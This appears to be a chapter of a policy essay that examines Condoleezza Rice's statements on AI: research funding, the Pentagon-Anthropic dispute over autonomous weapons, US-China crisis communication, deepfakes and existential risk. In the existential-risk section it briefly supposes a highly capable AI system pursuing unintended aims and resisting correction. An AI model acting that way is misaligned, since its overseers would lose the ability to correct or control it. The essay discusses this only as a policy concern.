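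The chapter's main policy theme is a shortage of public resources. The CREATE AI Act of 2025 provides for $2.6 billion over six years for a shared national pool of computing and data for academics, while technology companies invested more than $27 billion in AI in 2023 alone. More than 70% of new AI doctorates in North America went to industry in 2022. The chapter also suggests that open models and cheaper training may weaken export controls, a doubt similar to Rice's own. It leaves policymakers to choose whether to hold China back, move faster at home, or try both.

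### Newer work at Hoover

SETR is part of Hoover's Technology Policy Accelerator, which Zegart leads. The Accelerator studies how new technology affects international politics, and in 2026 it added a Tech Futures Lab to prepare for technological surprises. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) set out the problem in May, and Maria Langan Riekhof presented the lab's mission at its first retreat on 23 and 24 June.

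According to the Hoover Institution's programme (2026), participants sorted advances expected within ten years into probable, possible and long shots. They debated common assumptions and worked out what might go wrong after someone solved a major world problem. Rice joined a panel on unexpected change with Arati Prabhakar, a former head of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and John Hennessy, chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

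Hoover's most direct proposals on AI came on 2 December 2026 from Philip Zelikow, a historian and former diplomat who has written two books with Rice. He wrote *Charting a Course through the Storm* for a Hoover team after private workshops with leading companies, governments and outside experts. According to the Hoover Institution's summary, *New Hoover Report Outlines a Near-Term Agenda to Rebuild Trust*, Zelikow thinks there is no time to wait for a formal system of federal regulation. He wants companies to sponsor an independent non-profit institute that would quickly share good engineering practice and new standards. He wants the government to act as if in a crisis, using its existing powers and money. He also wants it to be more open about how it reviews models before release, and to set up a joint centre to warn of threats at home and abroad.

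Rice has not adopted the proposals made by Zelikow and his team. They would fit her preference for light regulation in one respect, because they need no new regulator, but they are far more urgent than anything she has said about regulation.

### Who influences whom

SETR's organisers say that in the year before the 2026 edition they briefed officials in Congress, the White House, the Commerce and Defense departments and the intelligence agencies, and ran training camps for congressional staff. Young said in 2025 that he had read every edition. This shows that policymakers listen, but the organisers name no law, budget or agency decision that changed as a result.

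The senators' support is weak evidence of SETR's influence, because they already agreed with much of its message. Before SETR existed, Young and Warner had helped pass the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidised chip factories and promised more research money. Young was already co-sponsoring the CREATE AI Act when SETR first launched. Policy has moved away from Rice's clearest demand, more research money. Congress dropped much of the promised increase, and the foreword to the 2026 edition records proposals for further cuts. SETR may still have taught many officials things they needed to know, which is its stated purpose, but that is very hard to measure.

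Industry's possible influence on the project is easier to see. Companies that explain a technology to officials can shape the rules for it, and the project has close ties to industry. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review website lists Thomas Siebel, the founder of C3.ai, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, in its author index. Zegart sits on the board of Kratos, a defence company, as her biography in the Review discloses. Companies would pay for Zelikow's proposed institute. In a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026, six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

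Rice answered on the podcast that she knows many of the people who run these companies, and that they are good citizens who want to be on the right side of history. Senators at her events were less trusting. Hickenlooper said that social media companies had knowingly harmed children and that AI could be worse, and he called for independent evaluation. Warner recalled a meeting where every AI executive raised a hand in favour of regulation, but he was little reassured because Congress had still done nothing about social media.

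The better argument for cooperation is that officials cannot write sensible rules for systems they do not understand, and much of the knowledge is inside the companies. That justifies asking companies for information, but not letting them decide the rules. Officials need experts who are independent of the companies to tell the difference.

Universities could supply those experts, which makes Rice's case for funding them stronger than she usually makes it sound. Few universities now have the means. In 2024 Princeton planned to buy 300 advanced Nvidia chips, while Meta planned to buy 350,000. Rice and her co-chairs warn in the Stanford Emerging Technology Review that independent study of AI's weaknesses is becoming more important and more difficult. She suggests that companies invest in university laboratories and exchange staff with them, but this would also make the academics less independent.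 Federal money for computing on campus would serve her purpose better, because a researcher who depends on an AI company for chips may hesitate to publish that company's failures.

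## What she says about military AI, disinformation and unforeseen events

Rice expects AI to do some harm, whoever leads in it. "Things will go wrong", she said in March 2026, comparing AI with fire, which cavemen probably took a while to learn not to touch. Her remarks on what might go wrong are mostly short and spread across interviews and speeches. They cover AI in war, unintended clashes between great powers, deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of real people), and AI as a threat to human existence. She goes into the most detail about unintended clashes because she has had to manage one.

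### AI in war

Rice has said little in public about human control over the use of force. Her clearest remarks come from *GoodFellows*, a discussion programme that the Hoover Institution (2026) recorded on 11 March, during the American air campaign against Iran. The host asked her about the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude.

A week earlier, the Pentagon had formally notified Anthropic that it considered the company a supply chain risk to national security. Rosen writes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that no American company had faced this before. Anthropic had refused contract language that would let the military use its technology for "all lawful purposes". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance inside the United States and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack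 targets without a further human decision.

Rice thought neither side in the debate had "covered themselves in glory", but most of her criticism applied to Anthropic's position. She called some of the scenarios far-fetched and far in the future, and doubted it was useful "to lay out constraints that may not be needed". She said that no self-respecting military would want AI in charge of systems in its nuclear programme, and that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal.

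The historian Niall Ferguson, a regular panellist on the programme, said that Anthropic's technology had helped the US Air Force choose targets in Iran, together with a system called Maven. Rice replied that there is AI-enabled warfare "and there should be". She saw no point in arguing with the Pentagon about "keeping human beings out of the loop", because she had never dealt with an organisation more conservative about the laws of war.

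Rice would rather have heard soldiers explain how an AI agent might help a young lieutenant make decisions "within the context of what he's been told to do". The officer stays in charge in that example, which is the closest she came to stating a rule. She did not say whether a person must approve each attack. Nor did she discuss speed, which matters because an officer with two seconds to check a machine's choice is hardly making a decision.

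Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said his clash with Anthropic followed a debate over AI in Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence system, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. Missile defence leaves very little time for a human to decide. Michael also said the military was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy, depending on the risk. The Pentagon was therefore already working on the question Rice passed over.

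Her legal assurance about surveillance is also weaker than it sounds, because a company that accepts "all lawful purposes" in practice accepts the government's view of what is lawful, at least until a court disagrees. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, while Rice was National Security Advisor, the National Security Agency began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and it continued for years. The government considered this lawful until a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law it relied on did not allow the collection.

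H.R. McMaster, a retired general and another former National Security Advisor, defended a position close to hers on the programme. He said that Congress, the courts and the Army's own rules already provide oversight, and that rules for a competitive technology work only if every competitor accepts them. This is a good argument for letting elected governments rather than suppliers decide how armies use AI. But it doesn't explain why the government should leave the limits vague, since the US military already follows laws of war that some of its enemies ignore.

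Rice was still on the board of C3.ai, which earns much of its money from military customers, when she made these comments, but nobody mentioned this on the programme. Her trust in the armed forces goes back to her work with the Joint Chiefs in the 1980s, so the board seat probably does not explain her view, but listeners should have known about it. The dispute continued long after that week. Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the Pentagon was standing by its decision in September.

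### Accidents between great powers

On 1 April 2001, less than three months after Rice became National Security Advisor, an American reconnaissance plane and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea. In her 2024 essay, Rice blames "a hot-dogging Chinese pilot" who hit the American plane and forced it down. It landed on the Chinese island of Hainan, where the authorities detained the crew.

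For three days, nobody in Washington could reach the Chinese leadership. Rice finally tracked down her Chinese counterpart at a barbecue in Argentina and persuaded the Argentines to bring him a phone. She begged him to make his leaders "take our call".

She writes that only then could the two governments defuse the crisis and free the crew. The call alone did not settle the matter, since China blamed the American plane and had lost its pilot. China held the 24 Americans for eleven days and released them after the US ambassador delivered a letter saying that the United States was very sorry for the pilot's death.

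Rice contrasts this with American dealings with Russia. During Russia's war with Georgia in 2008, US aircraft flew Georgian troops home from Iraq to join the fight. Admiral Michael Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, stayed in contact with his Russian counterpart so that nobody would misread the flights. In a Hoover Institution podcast with the historian Andrew Roberts in summer 2025, Rice gave another example, from 11 September 2001. The White House made sure Vladimir Putin knew that American forces were going on alert, so that he could lower the readiness of his own. She said officials knew from Cold War history to avoid "a spiral of alerts", in which each side prepares for war because the other is doing so.

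In 2024 she wrote that Washington and Beijing had "none of the deconfliction measures" that Washington and Moscow have for keeping their forces from colliding or misreading each other. She welcomed the return of talks between the US and Chinese militaries that year, but said they fell far short of what was needed to prevent "accidental catastrophe". She thought China's growing nuclear arsenal made this worse, because a balance between three nuclear powers is harder to keep than one between two.

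The arrangements with China were much more limited, as she said, but she was wrong that there were none. The two governments had agreed on regular maritime safety talks in 1998, a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008 and rules for encounters at sea in 2014. But Chinese officials stopped using these arrangements when relations were bad. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Rice's barbecue story illustrates the same problem in 2001, when the Americans could phone Beijing but nobody in authority there would answer.

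Her essay turns from these dangers to an "arms race" in AI and other new technologies, without explaining how AI might change a crisis like the one over Hainan. AI could make the cause of a crisis harder to establish. In the Hainan case, both governments could see a damaged plane on a runway. If an AI system disabled a power grid or a military network, neither government might know at first whether the cause was an attack, a crime or a fault. A quick explanation from the other side would be valuable if the government receiving it believed it.

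In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an alert system for AI incidents, ChinaTechNews reported. Rice had called for something similar in 2024, though she did not discuss AI incidents then. Her experience suggests that a good way to judge the system is whether a senior official answers within hours, even when the answer is embarrassing. The two governments could test this with unannounced drills.

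Rice has said that any improvement in US-China relations must start in Beijing. A crisis line has to be an exception, because it isn't much use if it works only between friendly governments. In 2001 Rice tracked down her Chinese counterpart without waiting for China's behaviour to improve.

### Deepfakes and democracy

Rice discussed AI and democratic values in public well before chatbots became popular. On 30 June 2020, two months before she began leading the Hoover Institution, she appeared at an online event with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, then co-director of Stanford's AI institute. Hoover's announcement of the event, *Ensuring America’s Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), called for developers to include diverse ways of thinking and to build equality, opportunity and individual freedom into AI. The organisers, not Rice, wrote this, and it is too general to show what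 she thought responsible AI would require.

In June 2023, Rice told journalism students at the Hearst awards by video that somebody had made a deepfake of a friend of hers who advises the Ukrainian government. The impostor was trying to get Ukrainian officials to reveal their army's movements. Lwowski, one of the prizewinners, reported that Rice called increasingly powerful AI tools a threat to democracy and national security.

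Her example supports the second claim better than the first, because the impostor was a spy trying to fool a few officials, not voters. Officials can protect themselves fairly easily by calling back on a number they already know. Voters who see a fake video of a candidate the night before an election can't check it that way.

According to Lwowski, Rice also wanted scientists to work out which regulations could prevent such problems from the start. She was more wary of regulation at the Atlantic Council on 24 September 2024 (date from Cookson, 2024, *Do you want Russia and China to shape the international environment?*). The council's president, Frederick Kempe, had asked her about surveillance states, lost jobs and Henry Kissinger's fears about AI. She replied that government had to find a proper role in how AI affects the economy, society, democracy and national security. But she wanted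 few restrictions, because regulators sometimes regulate what they do not understand. She did not mention deepfakes in her answer, although a presidential election was six weeks away.

The two positions are compatible if scientists first work out what would help and regulators then act on it. Rice has not said what should happen when a technology spreads faster than scientists can study it, as deepfakes did.

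Rice has a good case that an open society finds its mistakes sooner, and she relies on journalists and congressional hearings to expose AI's failures. Deepfakes are a particular problem for this argument because it depends on the public being able to tell which evidence is real. Once convincing fakes are common, a company or a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Rice therefore has more reason than most to support ways of proving where a recording came from.

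### AI as a threat to human existence

In the same 2024 interview, Rice called herself "a little bit more of a techno-optimist" than Kissinger and wondered whether living in Silicon Valley had made her one. She said people have been much better at acquiring knowledge than at using it wisely. As an example, she said that splitting the atom gave the world electricity and medical isotopes, but "we also built the bomb".

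The comparison is a good one, and she could have taken it further. The United States won the race to build the bomb but lost its monopoly four years later. Despite having been first, it then depended for its safety partly on test bans, inspections, a hotline to Moscow and the habits she remembered on 11 September.

She sounded less comfortable in 2025. In the podcast with Roberts, she recommended Li's memoir, *The Worlds I See*, and agreed that AI was a "civilizational technology" on the scale of the printing press. When Roberts suggested the world was not ready for it, she replied, "We're not ready for that. And we better get ready".

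On *GoodFellows* the following March, she said her computer science friends were split on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive at all. She called the question of what it might do to humans "an interesting debate". She joked that if somebody does build a robot run by AGI, she wants "her to speak English, not Chinese".

The joke works only if the robot obeys the people who built it. People who fear that AI could cause human extinction worry mainly that a very capable system might pursue aims nobody intended and resist correction. In that case, its makers' nationality would matter much less than whether they had tested it properly. Rice's argument for democratic leadership applies far better to a bad government misusing AI than to a system its makers can't control.

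Rice has tried harder to calm fears of this kind than to examine them. She said on the same programme that she wished Hollywood's first AI robot had not been a killer, and that it would be nicer to picture one helping your grandmother get dressed. At BNY's INSITE conference in 2026, she said Americans were more sceptical of AI than people anywhere else in the developed world. Funds Society (2026) reported that she blamed talk of lost jobs, high energy use and danger to people. She also described a friend's 11-year-old daughter who was very polite to her chatbot. When her father reminded her that it was just software, the girl replied that "when they come for us" her name would be among those who had treated it well.

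Better stories would not remove the fears that are justified, and Rice herself accepts that nobody can predict all of AI's problems.

### The debate with Thomas Friedman

On 19 October 2026, Rice gave her advice on preparing for an AI disaster in a Stanford speaker series called "Will America Fail the Midterms?". She spoke alongside Thomas Friedman, the New York Times foreign affairs columnist. Fallon (2026) covered the event in *Condoleezza Rice and journalist Thomas Friedman debate American militaristic foreign policy*.

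Friedman said the world was waiting for a "Goldilocks moment", an AI event big enough to make the United States and China agree on proper guardrails but not so big that it ends the world. Rice warned that "something's going to happen that nobody foresaw". She wanted the government to prepare with early warning systems, intelligence on what "the adversary is doing" and a plan for consequence management, which means deciding in advance how to limit the damage from an event it could not prevent.

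Friedman was probably describing how politics works more than recommending that governments wait for an accident. Waiting would be reckless, because nobody can choose the size of the accident, and it might not produce good rules. After 11 September the Bush administration acted quickly, and one result was the warrantless surveillance programme that Rice later had to defend, so she knows better than most how governments act when they are frightened. If a government works out its rules before an accident, it can at least debate them calmly.

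An advantage of her advice is that Washington can follow it without China's agreement. However, she spoke of watching the adversary, and an unforeseen event might begin in a leading American laboratory. Foreign intelligence would give no warning of that, so somebody would have to watch the companies as well.

She may also be wrong that nobody will foresee it, since there was some warning of the attacks of 2001. Rice told Roberts that they had felt as if they came "out of the blue", but added that there had been some intelligence about the use of aeroplanes, and that officials had mistakenly assumed terrorists would hijack one and hold it on the ground. A month before the attacks, President Bush's daily intelligence briefing carried the headline "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US".

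An AI disaster could easily follow the same course, since researchers have been publishing warnings about AI for years. Besides new information, an early warning system would then need officials who take unwelcome reports seriously and engineers who can make them without losing their jobs.

At the end of the evening, somebody asked how to think about AI as an existential threat. Rice said people still had choices to make that might not lead to catastrophe, and that "it is not inevitable". Few people who worry about extinction think it is inevitable. But a government that believed there was a one-in-ten chance of it would surely do more than prepare for consequence management, which would be impossible if nobody survived.

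### Whether preparation is enough in a race

Racing can make accidents more likely. A company or government that fears falling behind can save time by testing less, while the whole world shares the risk. The temptation to do this is greatest when the race is close, as Rice believes it is. Preparation reduces the harm each accident does. If racing doubles the chance of an accident and good planning halves the damage, the expected harm is unchanged.

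Rice told the Atlantic Council that the United States should "run hard and fast", partly because the race was already under way. Her best defence is that the danger would remain if only the United States slowed down, because Chinese developers could still have an accident and their government might conceal it. That is a strong argument against a halt by one country, but a much weaker one against an extra month of testing.

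At BNY, Rice came closer to discussing prevention than she did with Friedman. She proposed a framework to bring together the interests of the companies that run AI infrastructure, the developers of the most advanced models and the federal government. It would aim to avoid "an AI 9/11" without slowing innovation. The report of her speech does not say what any of them would have to do.

Sebastian Mallaby, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and that these goals partly conflict. He calls this the AI trilemma in the Council's *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”* (2026). Rice wants all three, which may not be possible. A serious accident would probably damage them all, because a frightened public would use AI less and demand harsher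 rules. She already worries that Chinese organisations are adopting AI faster than American ones. By her own standards, then, competing well includes spending some time on safety.

Export controls, which Rice values only for the delay they cause, could provide some of that time. She wants American companies to use the delay to get further ahead, but they could use part of it for testing instead. A longer lead would leave more time for this, since a month of testing would take up a third of a three-month lead but only an eighteenth of an eighteen-month one.
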